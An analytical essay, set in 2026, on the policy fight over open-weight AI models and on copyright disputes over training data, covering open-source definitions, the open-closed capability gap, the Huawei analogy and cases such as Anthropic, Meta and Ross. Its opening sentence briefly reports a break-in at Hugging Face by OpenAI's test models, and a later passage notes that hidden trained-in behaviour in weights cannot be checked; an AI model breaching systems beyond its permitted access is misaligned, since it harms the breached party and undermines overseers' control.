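Officials can't switch off an open model as they did Anthropic's in June, so those who worry about open models have to act before release or forbid people to use the copies. Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, in the same week that the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reads the industry's response as an effort to stop Washington from cracking down on open models. That response included *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Microsoft published on 24 July.

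The signatories argue from one precedent, open-source software. They write that it now supports most of the internet and that the American military and federal agencies rely on it. They expect open weights to do as much for AI, for four reasons: outsiders can inspect the models, many reviewers make them safer, rivals compete, and customers control the technology they depend on. All four were broadly true of open-source software, but whether they are true of open weights depends on what people get when they download them.

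### What the signatories leave out of the 1980s

The movement that the signatories praise called itself free software because founders such as Richard Stallman thought users had a right to run, study, change and share programs, whether or not sharing made the programs better. The signatories write instead about innovation, cost and American strength. Stallman would object to closed models even if they turned out cheaper and better, but someone who accepts only the signatories' reasons would have no grounds to.

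The term "open weights" also drops the GPL's requirement to pass the freedoms on. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) says "There is no GPL for weights." It calls a community built on open-weight releases "a tenancy" because a company can publish a model, keep the data and training code, and stop releasing models whenever it likes. OpenUK goes too far when it adds that the company could withdraw the model tomorrow, since nobody can delete the copies, but the company can decline to release its next model.

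Companies could always do that with much open-source software too, since many popular licences, unlike the GPL, let people build closed products from shared code. Users coped because they could continue developing the source code themselves. So the most important difference is probably the source code. Weights have no obvious equivalent, and people who have worked on open source for decades disagree about what it would be.

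### What counts as the source

Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its intermediate calculations, which customers of a closed model can't do. But outsiders usually can't tell from the weights which books, private records or test questions the developer used in training. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed calling such releases "open weights" rather than open source. One of his readers compared weights to machine code, much as Rozenshtein does. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers routinely adapt published weights but hardly ever improve a program by editing its machine code.

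The Open Source Initiative had long required that a program come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. In late October 2024 it published a definition that applies the same test to AI. To call a model open source, the Open Source Initiative now expects its developer to release:

- the weights and other settings, on terms that let anyone use and share them;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model;
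- "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, developers must share any training data that they can legally share, and say where to get data that is public or for sale. They need only describe data that they can't share. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that a stricter rule would confine open source to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields such as medicine, where privacy law protects patients' records. The Initiative also denies that training data is source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line and can rebuild it exactly, but even a model's creators struggle to repeat its training.

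More than 20 organisations, including Mozilla, endorsed the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, according to Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). OpenForum Europe, which lobbies for open technology, found the definition's spirit "clear and sensible". Others were furious. Schneier holds that the training data is the source code, because developers use it to program the model. Bruce Perens, who helped found the Initiative, takes the same view in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025).

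The most pointed criticism came from Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. Kühn (2024) objects in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. He says the Initiative set its standard low because it wanted some existing systems to pass, which favoured the companies that had built them. Before that, he could always tell people that anything the Initiative called open source gave them all the freedoms they deserved. He isn't sure what the right rule is and expects the best minds to need at least a decade to find one. He thinks the Initiative should have published recommendations in the meantime.

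The Free Software Foundation took a firmer view the same month, announcing in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) that an AI application is free only if its software is free and its training data respects the same four freedoms. Its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference add that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The Foundation would call a model trained on private medical records nonfree, but might excuse people who use it to diagnose disease.

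So both organisations might let a hospital use the same model but disagree over what to call it. In a thread on the Initiative's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a defender of the 2024 text emphasised this overlap. But the name matters because the EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some free and open-source models from some of its documentation requirements.

Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, has not decided whether a model can be free software. A decision might have settled the matter for many programmers, since the Initiative based its original software definition on Debian's guidelines. In April 2025 a developer, Mo Zhou, proposed a resolution that models without their original training data or program do not meet those guidelines, which would keep them out of Debian's main collection (Debian's *General Resolution* (2025)). Zhou withdrew it in May,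 saying the community was not ready to vote (Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025)). In August 2026 Debian's developers voted on a different question, whether contributors may use AI, and chose a permissive option (Debian's *General Resolution* (2026)).

Software Freedom Conservancy admits in its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* that no system meets the organization's ideal, and it accepts proprietary AI tools as a compromise when they greatly speed up work on free software.

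For a quarter of a century, the free software and open source camps disagreed about ethics but approved nearly the same licences, because both needed the source code. Businesses wanted it so that they could fix and extend programs, and activists wanted it so that they could be independent of the programs' owners. With AI, a business can adapt a model using only the weights, but someone who wants to be independent of the developer also needs the training data and the means to retrain it.

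Kühn feared that industry would take advantage of a lax definition, but so far the best-known developers haven't met even the Initiative's. In September 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside its results, but the data requirement comes from the 2024 text. The Initiative's volunteers did pass several models, including Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from AI2, both non-profits, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

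The signatories of the July letter are careful to call their models "open weight" and never open source, though they cite the open-source movement's record. They also ask the government to invest in shared datasets but don't offer to publish their own.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Eric Raymond, the Initiative's other founder, summed up the security case for open source as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The signatories make the same case for AI when they write that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. In software the argument works because someone who finds a flaw can pass it to people who can mend it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline of a recent example. On 19 August 2026 researchers at the security firm Wiz found a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a great many websites. Within two days they had confirmed that a stranger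 could use it to run commands on sites built with Drupal and WordPress. They told PHP's maintainers on 24 August, and the maintainers published a repaired version on 21 October, the day the public heard about the flaw. (The researchers had help from two closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.)

Outsiders can also find failures in an open model, often more easily than in a closed one. But nobody can trace those failures to a faulty line of code. The developer trains the model on examples of better behaviour and tests it again, without proof that the fault is gone or that the training hasn't made something else worse.

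A repair also depends on users wanting it. Website owners want PHP's repair because the flaw puts their own sites at risk. But if an open model's fault is that it explains how to make a virus, someone who wants to make one will keep the old version. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". So the case for many reviewers probably holds for faults that hurt the person running the model, such as a tendency to write insecure code, and mostly fails for abilities that hurt other people. Outside review doesn't always require open weights either, since Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable's safeguards without them.

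### How far open models trail

The signatories' claim about competition depends partly on whether open models are good enough to compete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and estimates how many months the best open models are behind closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* adds estimates for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate for cybersecurity by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mozilla used measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete.

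| Estimate by | Date | Ability | Open models' lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
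| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch's index was 8 points in May, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch thinks the gap widened slightly after October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), while Mozilla announced in July that it had narrowed to 3%. The two groups use different tests and units, so they disagree less than it seems.

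The gap between open and closed models on a single test can close quickly. Mozilla's July edition reported 83.4% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 67.9% for the best open model (Carey, in *Mozilla Report*). By September, the open model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and the leading closed model 88.8. K3 also ranked first when developers voted on website designs without knowing which model made them, but it remained well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on professional work graded by experts. On a test of finding several items in a very long text, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another leading open model, scored 41%, against 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mozilla notes that model developers ran most of these comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to be "in perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities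 they lack.

For ordinary work, a four-month lag matters little, especially at a lower price. On 1 September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. In August DeepSeek received more weekly requests than any other developer on the marketplace OpenRouter, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. These figures are good evidence for the signatories' claim, at least among people who choose models.

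The lag does more to weaken the signatories' claim about defence. They say defenders need models with capabilities comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. Three days after the letter, Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open security tools. Cybersecurity is one of the areas where the lag is longest. Open models still help defenders when closed models refuse their requests, as Hugging Face found, but a defender who has only open models may face an attacker whose model is half a year ahead.

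It is less clear that open weights create lasting competition among the companies that make models. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of AI use and earned 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) puts their share of use at 20% and gives the same revenue figure. About 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads, so a few developers' choices become the defaults for many users. Volunteers can maintain a neglected program in their spare time, but someone has to fund the training of a new model. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its price for generating text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one, the first rise in an open model's list price that Mozilla records.

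### What the user controls

The claim about control survives best, since the June shutdown would not have touched people who run a model on their own machines.

Users' control over open models has limits that software users seldom faced. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of computing power or infrastructure as an obstacle to using open models and 24% named upkeep, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Some licences also reserve powers for the developer. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The free software movement would reject both terms, because its first freedom is to run a program for any purpose. Other popular models have no such terms, and the Open Source Initiative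 has approved the licences of half of the ten most used.

The Initiative also thinks that weights alone may leave users unable to fully audit, adapt, improve or secure a model. Users can adjust the model they have, but most must wait for the developer's next release to get a substantially better one.

### The Huawei comparison

People who want to restrict Chinese models look to a different precedent, Huawei. The Chinese company became the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment and sold its network gear to much of the world, often with cheap loans from the Chinese state. American officials feared that Beijing would use the gear to spy or to shut networks down in a war. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Six years later the work is unfinished, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma,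 2026), an essay for the national security site Lawfare.

Officials conclude from this that Chinese technology should be kept out before anyone depends on it. Seven senators cited the removal programme when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, and the defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models. By September 2026 the administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. The July signatories, who reason by analogy with open-source software, want the government to avoid premature restrictions and invest in American alternatives.

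Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, thinks both camps pay too much attention to the weight file, "one to ban it, one to bless it." She argues that the Huawei comparison fails for the file itself, because buyers of a Huawei switch still need Huawei, while a weight file works without its maker and officials can't remove it from a network as they can a radio. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases.

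She also thinks Americans misremember what went wrong with Huawei. There is no publicly confirmed case of China using a backdoor in Huawei equipment for state espionage. China did become the supplier that other countries had to return to. This doesn't entirely remove the concern about spying. A Chinese developer can't access a downloaded model, but a buyer can't be certain that the developer didn't train unwelcome behavior into it, because nobody can interpret the weights well enough to check.

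Sharma finds the comparison much stronger for what surrounds the weights file, such as chips, cloud services and training programs for workers. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national phone network, without the economic conditions that Western lenders attached. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition, and it later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to recover some bargaining power. Sharma sees the same pattern in AI. The "sovereign AI" that Malaysia announced in 2025 was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has opened cloud services in Egypt alongside an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. DeepSeek released a model in a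 data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it was released.

Sharma acknowledges that American companies also give things away to sell something else. Meta's licence has its own commercial clause, and Nvidia promotes national AI projects because they buy its chips. She thinks China differs because the state backs the chips, the data centres and the loans.

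The dependency Sharma describes is mostly a forecast. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. She says a ministry able to switch next quarter is only "a shopper", and the danger would come if its software, its engineers' training and its customised models tied it to one supplier faster than it could move. OpenUK started from free software and reached nearly the same concern, that users depend on whoever makes the next version.

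Sharma would accept limits on what the government buys and inspections of both open and closed models. She also wants the United States to offer other countries open models worth adopting, along with computing power and financing. This goes further than the July letter, which asks for computing power for American startups and researchers. Almost nobody was making such an offer when she wrote in September, though Mozilla reported that month that a major American laboratory had resumed releasing models with open weights.

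The Chinese government may test her argument, since it is reportedly considering export controls on its own labs' most advanced weights. If it imposed them, countries that had adopted Chinese models would keep the files they had downloaded but would need another supplier for better models. Their engineers would then learn how hard it is to switch.

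## Whether training on copyrighted work is like file-sharing

The July letter asks the government to invest in shared datasets, but most of the books, articles and songs a developer would want in them are copyrighted. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its articles. When the Trump administration took OpenAI's side in September 2026, a Times spokesman said it was backing AI companies against the creators "whose work they stole" (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). Record labels talked about Napster's users in much the same way, but EFF thinks training is closer to reading.

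People who disagree about whether training is like file-sharing are partly arguing about different acts. A developer first obtains copies of other people's work, then trains a model on them, and later runs the model, which may produce something close to an original. One of these acts could be lawful and another unlawful, and lawyers cite different precedents for each.

| Act | Ruling that copyright owners cite | Ruling that developers cite |
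| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining copies | *Napster* (2001): downloading whole songs for free is not fair use | *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015): Google could copy whole library books to build a search tool |
| Training | *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023): a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair use | *Google v. Oracle* (2021): Google could copy another company's code to build a new platform |
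| Producing output | *Grokster* (2005): a company that encourages infringement is liable for it | *Sony* (1984), the Betamax case, and *Cox* (2026): supplying a product or service with lawful uses is not enough for liability |

### Obtaining the copies

Anthropic built its library of books by downloading millions from pirate websites and by buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Three authors, led by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, sued in 2024. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) describes how Judge William Alsup, ruling in June 2025, analysed the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately. He found that the training was fair use. The scanning was also fair use because Anthropic had paid for each book and only changed its format. The pirated library was not fair use, even though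 the company planned to train on some of the books.

That left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. American copyright law lets an owner claim at least $750 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The case covered about 482,000 books, so potential damages ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and by then authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). One of the authors' lawyers called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history.

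The piracy comparison worked in court and was expensive for Anthropic, but it may not help authors much in future. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the author nothing more, and the author earns no royalty if the copy is second-hand. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review his opinion on training, and other judges are free to ignore it.

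File-sharing law applied more directly in the case against Meta. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over books that Meta had downloaded from "shadow libraries", large unauthorised collections such as LibGen and Anna's Archive. Meta used BitTorrent, which cuts a file into pieces and has its downloaders swap them with each other, so users normally upload while they download. Continuing to upload after obtaining the whole file is called "seeding".

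Judge Vince Chhabria, who sits in the same court as Alsup, considered the downloading together with its final purpose, training, and found it fair in June 2025. The uploading was still in dispute. TorrentFreak's *Meta Says it Made Sure Not to Seed Any Pirated Books* reported Meta's early position that it had taken precautions against seeding. Evidence later showed that an engineer had written a script to stop seeding, but apparently not the uploading that happens during a download.

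In early 2026 Meta added a new defence, arguing that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use (Van der Sar, *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*). It said that BitTorrent users upload by design and that torrents were the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. Whitford (2026), in *Meta asserts fair use for distributing pirated books in US copyright case*, notes that Napster failed to establish that sharing pirated work can be legal.

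Meta's argument is a little better than Napster's, because Napster's users wanted songs to listen to and Meta wanted books as training data. However, that purpose can help justify only Meta's own copies. The strangers who received pieces of books from Meta's computers weren't all training language models, and it is hard to see how Meta's research makes their copies fair. Meta can still say that it uploaded little and that those people would have got the pieces from someone else, but that is an argument about how much harm it did.

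The parties are now arguing over whether Meta could have turned off uploading. Publishers suing Meta in related cases asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had set up their torrent software, hoping to show that uploading was a setting Meta declined to change. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to make the two companies answer, since an expert could test the software. On 11 September he ordered Meta to hand over a record of every command its staff typed on the servers it used for torrenting. Meta faces a similar suit from a maker of pornographic films, which a judge allowed to go ahead in June (Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*).

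EFF had asked Chhabria not to let the piracy decide the case, calling fair use "too important to be determined by a tangential issue" in its brief (Bloomberg Law, *Digital Rights Nonprofit Defends Meta’s Pirated Books Use for AI*, 2025). Alsup's ruling suggests that EFF had less reason to worry, because he held Anthropic liable for its pirated library and still found the training fair.

### What Cox changes

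On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox* that an internet provider isn't liable for its customers' piracy unless it intended its service to be used that way. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

Hours later Chhabria let the Kadrey plaintiffs add a claim of contributory liability, on the theory that Meta's uploads helped other people infringe, even though he thought their lawyers' excuses for the delay were "a bunch of doubletalk". Meta told him about the *Cox* ruling the same day, in another torrenting case. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, expected the ruling to test the new claim but saw a limit, since Cox sold internet access to people who used BitTorrent, whereas Meta used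 BitTorrent itself. If the two cases are alike, Meta is in the position of Cox's customers, whom the ruling doesn't protect. The plaintiffs' other claim, that Meta distributed the books directly, doesn't depend on *Cox*.

### Training on them

File-sharing precedents are much less relevant to training. Napster's users got songs to listen to, whereas training on a novel slightly changes a model's weights without showing the novel to anyone. The closest precedents concern tools that copy a lot of material but show users little of it, such as Google's book search, which showed readers only snippets.

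Alsup and Chhabria both found that training transforms the work, in the sense that it serves a new purpose. They disagreed about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Alsup thought the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. Chhabria rejected that comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in almost no time.

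Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm authors. A model might reproduce their books, but Llama, Meta's model, would not produce more than about 50 words of any of them. Authors might lose the fees that developers would otherwise pay for training, but that argument is circular, because developers owe fees only if the use isn't fair. Finally, people might use models to flood the market with books that compete with the originals without copying them, which he called market dilution. He thought this argument would often win, but the authors suing Meta had barely made it and had offered no real evidence, so Meta won.

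He called his ruling "limited" and blamed the plaintiffs, who "made the wrong arguments". He dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that AI development would stop if companies lost such cases. If the books are as necessary as the companies say, he wrote, the companies will find a way to pay for them (Publishers Weekly). In June 2026 the plaintiffs asked him for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had ruled in different ways (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

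#### The Justice Department's filing

On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice told the New York court hearing the Times's case that training language models on written work is fair use. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) separates acquisition, training and output, much as Alsup did, and defends only the training. The department takes no position on pirated libraries and accepts that some outputs may not be fair.

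The lawyers also dispute the market dilution theory. Copyright protects an author's expression but not a genre, so a new detective novel can draw readers away from an older one without infringing, as long as it copies nothing from it. The lawyers point out that Chhabria acknowledged the theory had never decided a case. They give the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. Under Chhabria's reasoning, they say, she would have owed Hemingway money for every book.

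The point about genre is strong, but the one about Didion is weaker. Like Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, the example of one gifted teenager with a typewriter doesn't address Chhabria's worry about scale. Chhabria can also point to the wording of the law, which requires judges to consider the effect of a use on the "potential market" for a work and doesn't require the harm to come from a similar work. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a 2025 report, which the government's lawyers call "threadbare".

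Matthew Sag, a law professor who has written about copying by machines since 2009, agrees with most of the filing but thinks it separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a model that is trained only on the Harry Potter novels and reliably writes new Harry Potter stories close to the originals. He says it would be very odd to treat those stories as irrelevant to whether the training was fair. He would analyse the two acts separately but let a judge consider how a developer handles outputs when assessing the training.

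Some of the filing has little to do with copyright. The lawyers warn that licence fees would be "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", and they praise an independent writer who used a language model to criticise the Times's reporting on data centres. The judge doesn't have to follow any of it, but it shows that the government regards the question as one of industrial policy and national security, which it never did with Napster.

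#### The Ross ruling

Four weeks later the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and the copyright owner won. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judgments.

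To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judgments, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's staff took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote the question came from. The trial judge found that the questions matched the wording of 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

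According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the trial judge found in 2025 that two of the four fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount used, favored Ross. The other two, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, favored Thomson Reuters, and he gave them more weight. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit agreed with the result in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a company that used a rival's material for a very similar purpose in order to compete with it. Ross had advertised itself against Thomson Reuters's Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched.

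The judges also wrote that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it only returned passages that already existed. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two more differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the work it copied. Even so, Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, thinks the ruling should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in the pending cases almost immediately.

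The Ross ruling weakens the argument that developers rely on most, and that the Justice Department also stresses, which is that training reveals nothing to the public. Ross lost even though its customers never saw the headnotes it had used as training data, only judgments, which anyone may copy. The ruling therefore probably matters most where a model competes with the work it learned from, as the Times says ChatGPT does with the news, and less for a novelist whose readers are unlikely to ask a chatbot for a replacement. It also binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and the big cases are in New York and California.

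Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to an earlier step, the finding that copyright covers the headnotes at all. The group, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, thinks the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would keep others from expressing the idea. The objection is reasonable, since there are few ways to state a point of law accurately and briefly, but it would not help a company that trained on novels.

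### Producing output

The old rulings about devices and services do apply here. The Times alleges that ChatGPT can reproduce parts of its articles. Music publishers led by Concord accuse Anthropic of knowingly enabling and profiting from its users' infringement. Claims like these rest partly on contributory liability, and *Cox* has made them harder to win, since a developer can argue that it also sells a general service that some customers misuse. A law professor who supported Sony in the case told Ritti and Whitford that such claims are weaker but still possible. The Copyright Alliance reads the ruling as covering only internet providers that don't copy or host anything themselves.

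That reading has some force against chatbots. Sony sold Betamax machines with no films on them and Cox stored no songs, but a chatbot can reproduce an article from the developer's own system when a user types a question. A copyright owner can therefore argue that the developer made the copy itself, without relying on contributory liability, and *Cox* is no defence to that claim. Developers reply that it takes strange prompts to produce such copies and that they try to prevent them. OpenAI says it has taken steps against reproducing articles, and Meta trained Llama not to reproduce long passages.

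A Munich court sided with the copyright owners in November 2025, in a lawsuit that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output, and found that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics. This is a lower court's decision about nine songs, but if other courts agree that weights can contain copies, publishing a model's weights could also mean distributing those copies.

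### Who can afford a licence

The Justice Department now shares EFF's objection that requiring licenses for training data would keep out new developers. It warns of an "oligopoly" of large technology companies, which might be the only ones able to pay for the licenses.

The Copyright Alliance replies that a voluntary market for licences already exists and is growing, so the courts have no reason to excuse anyone from paying. Developers have signed agreements with news organisations, record labels and picture libraries. The Justice Department concedes that publishers have sold access to live and paywalled material, and says they could keep doing so however the courts rule on training.

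Sag thinks these deals cover a tiny fraction of what the leading models need, despite the headlines they get. Music societies such as ASCAP manage millions of rights, he says, but training draws on billions. Meta's experience seems to support him. It tried to license books and gave up because the process was harder than it expected, according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. But Meta could also get books for free from shadow libraries, so its failure doesn't show how much a company could license if it had to.

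Copyright claims clearly weigh more on small companies, and Ross is the best evidence for EFF's argument about concentration. Thomson Reuters, a large publisher, sued the startup, which closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the case. No court decided whether Ross had done anything wrong until years later (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)). Anthropic, meanwhile, could pay $1.5 billion, less than 0.2% of its valuation in May.

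Free training data would not necessarily produce many competitors. Whittaker and her co-authors would point out that a startup with every book would still need chips. Lawmakers also have more options than EFF implies. They could exempt small developers or set up a collective licence with fees that rise with revenue. A collective licence would handle the scale better than millions of separate contracts, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the money. Mozilla is planning a marketplace for licensed data, betting that small developers can buy what they need.

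### Europe's exceptions for text mining

European lawmakers settled much of this question before most people had heard of language models. In the 2010s, scientists wanted to run software over thousands of journal articles, for example to find links between genes and diseases that no single reader would notice. This kind of mining requires copying the articles, and publishers wanted to control it separately, even when a university already subscribed to the journal. Research libraries and scientists campaigned under the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine".

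The European Commission's proposal of 2016 covered only research organisations. Campaigners for libraries, startups and technology companies pushed for more, and the copyright directive that the EU adopted in 2019 contains two exceptions:

- Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries and museums mine anything they can lawfully access, for scientific research. Publishers can't remove this right by contract.
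- Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible work for any purpose, including profit, unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. For material online, the owner has to do this in a form that machines can read.

A developer that copies web pages to find statistical patterns in them fits the wording of Article 4, whether or not anyone had chatbots in mind when it was written. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made the connection explicit by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting owners' reservations. They must also publish a summary of what they trained on. German courts have also applied the exceptions to AI. In 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a dataset of nearly six billion links to captioned images, and a higher court upheld the result the following year. The Munich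 judges held, however, that the exceptions don't cover a model that has memorised whole lyrics.

A licensing duty would require developers to get permission, whereas Article 4 requires owners to object before a developer copies their work. Many authors don't control the websites where their work appears, and an objection made today doesn't affect a model that has already been trained. Axel Voss, the German politician who steered the directive through the European Parliament, has complained that the law leaves a gap over generative AI and favours large technology companies. The directive is clearer than American law about piracy, though. Both exceptions require lawful access, so they don't cover copying from a pirated library, however worthy the purpose. Alsup reached roughly the same conclusion.

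### Distillation and the word "theft"

The film industry told cinema audiences in the 2000s that downloading a film was like stealing a car. Opponents replied that copying, unlike theft, doesn't take the original from its owner, who loses at most a sale. The US Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), when it held that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not "stolen" goods under a federal law on transporting stolen property.

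AI companies that defend training on other people's writing now object when rivals train on their models' answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers, a complaint many people found ironic. Since then Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting millions of Claude's answers, and the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

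These positions are partly consistent. Anthropic's complaint is largely about access, since it says the laboratories used fraudulent accounts. Someone can think it is fair to learn from text but wrong to lie to get it. Alsup drew a similar distinction about Anthropic's own library, so the company can rely on it if it accepts that it once obtained text wrongly itself.

Amodei's other reason is security. He thinks distillation helps Chinese developers get by with fewer chips. That worry would be just as serious if the developers had paid for every answer under their own names, so it isn't about property, and "theft" is the wrong word for it.

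As a third defence, a company might say that distillers copy its answers to build a direct substitute for its product, whereas a chatbot is no substitute for a novel. *Ross* supports that reasoning, but the Times relies on it too when it accuses OpenAI of using its journalism to build "substitutive products". Publishers can therefore use the same argument against an AI company that condemns distillers for competing with their source.

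A company that defends training on copyrighted work is plainly inconsistent if it objects to others learning from its chatbot's answers, when its objection is to the learning itself. The Justice Department describes training as picking up "statistical patterns in written text", which also fairly describes what a distiller does with those answers. Copyright gives the companies little help. The US Copyright Office won't register work that has no human author, an appeals court upheld that position in 2025, and developers' own terms generally give users whatever rights exist in the answers. The companies are left mostly with contract law, because those terms usually forbid customers to train competing models. But many websites also had terms against automated copying when AI companies collected their pages, and a developer that ignored those terms has a weak case for insisting on its own.

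The July letter is more consistent than most of the complaints, since its signatories object only to unlawful distillation. OpenAI is one of them.

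## Whether an AI company is a host or a maker

Copyright owners try to show that a chatbot's answers copy other people's words. People who sue because a chatbot defamed them or harmed their child often have to show that its answers are more than other people's words, because Section 230 may protect a company that only passes on what others wrote. Developers defend training by arguing that it produces something new, but the more original a chatbot's answers are, the less likely Section 230 is to protect the developer.

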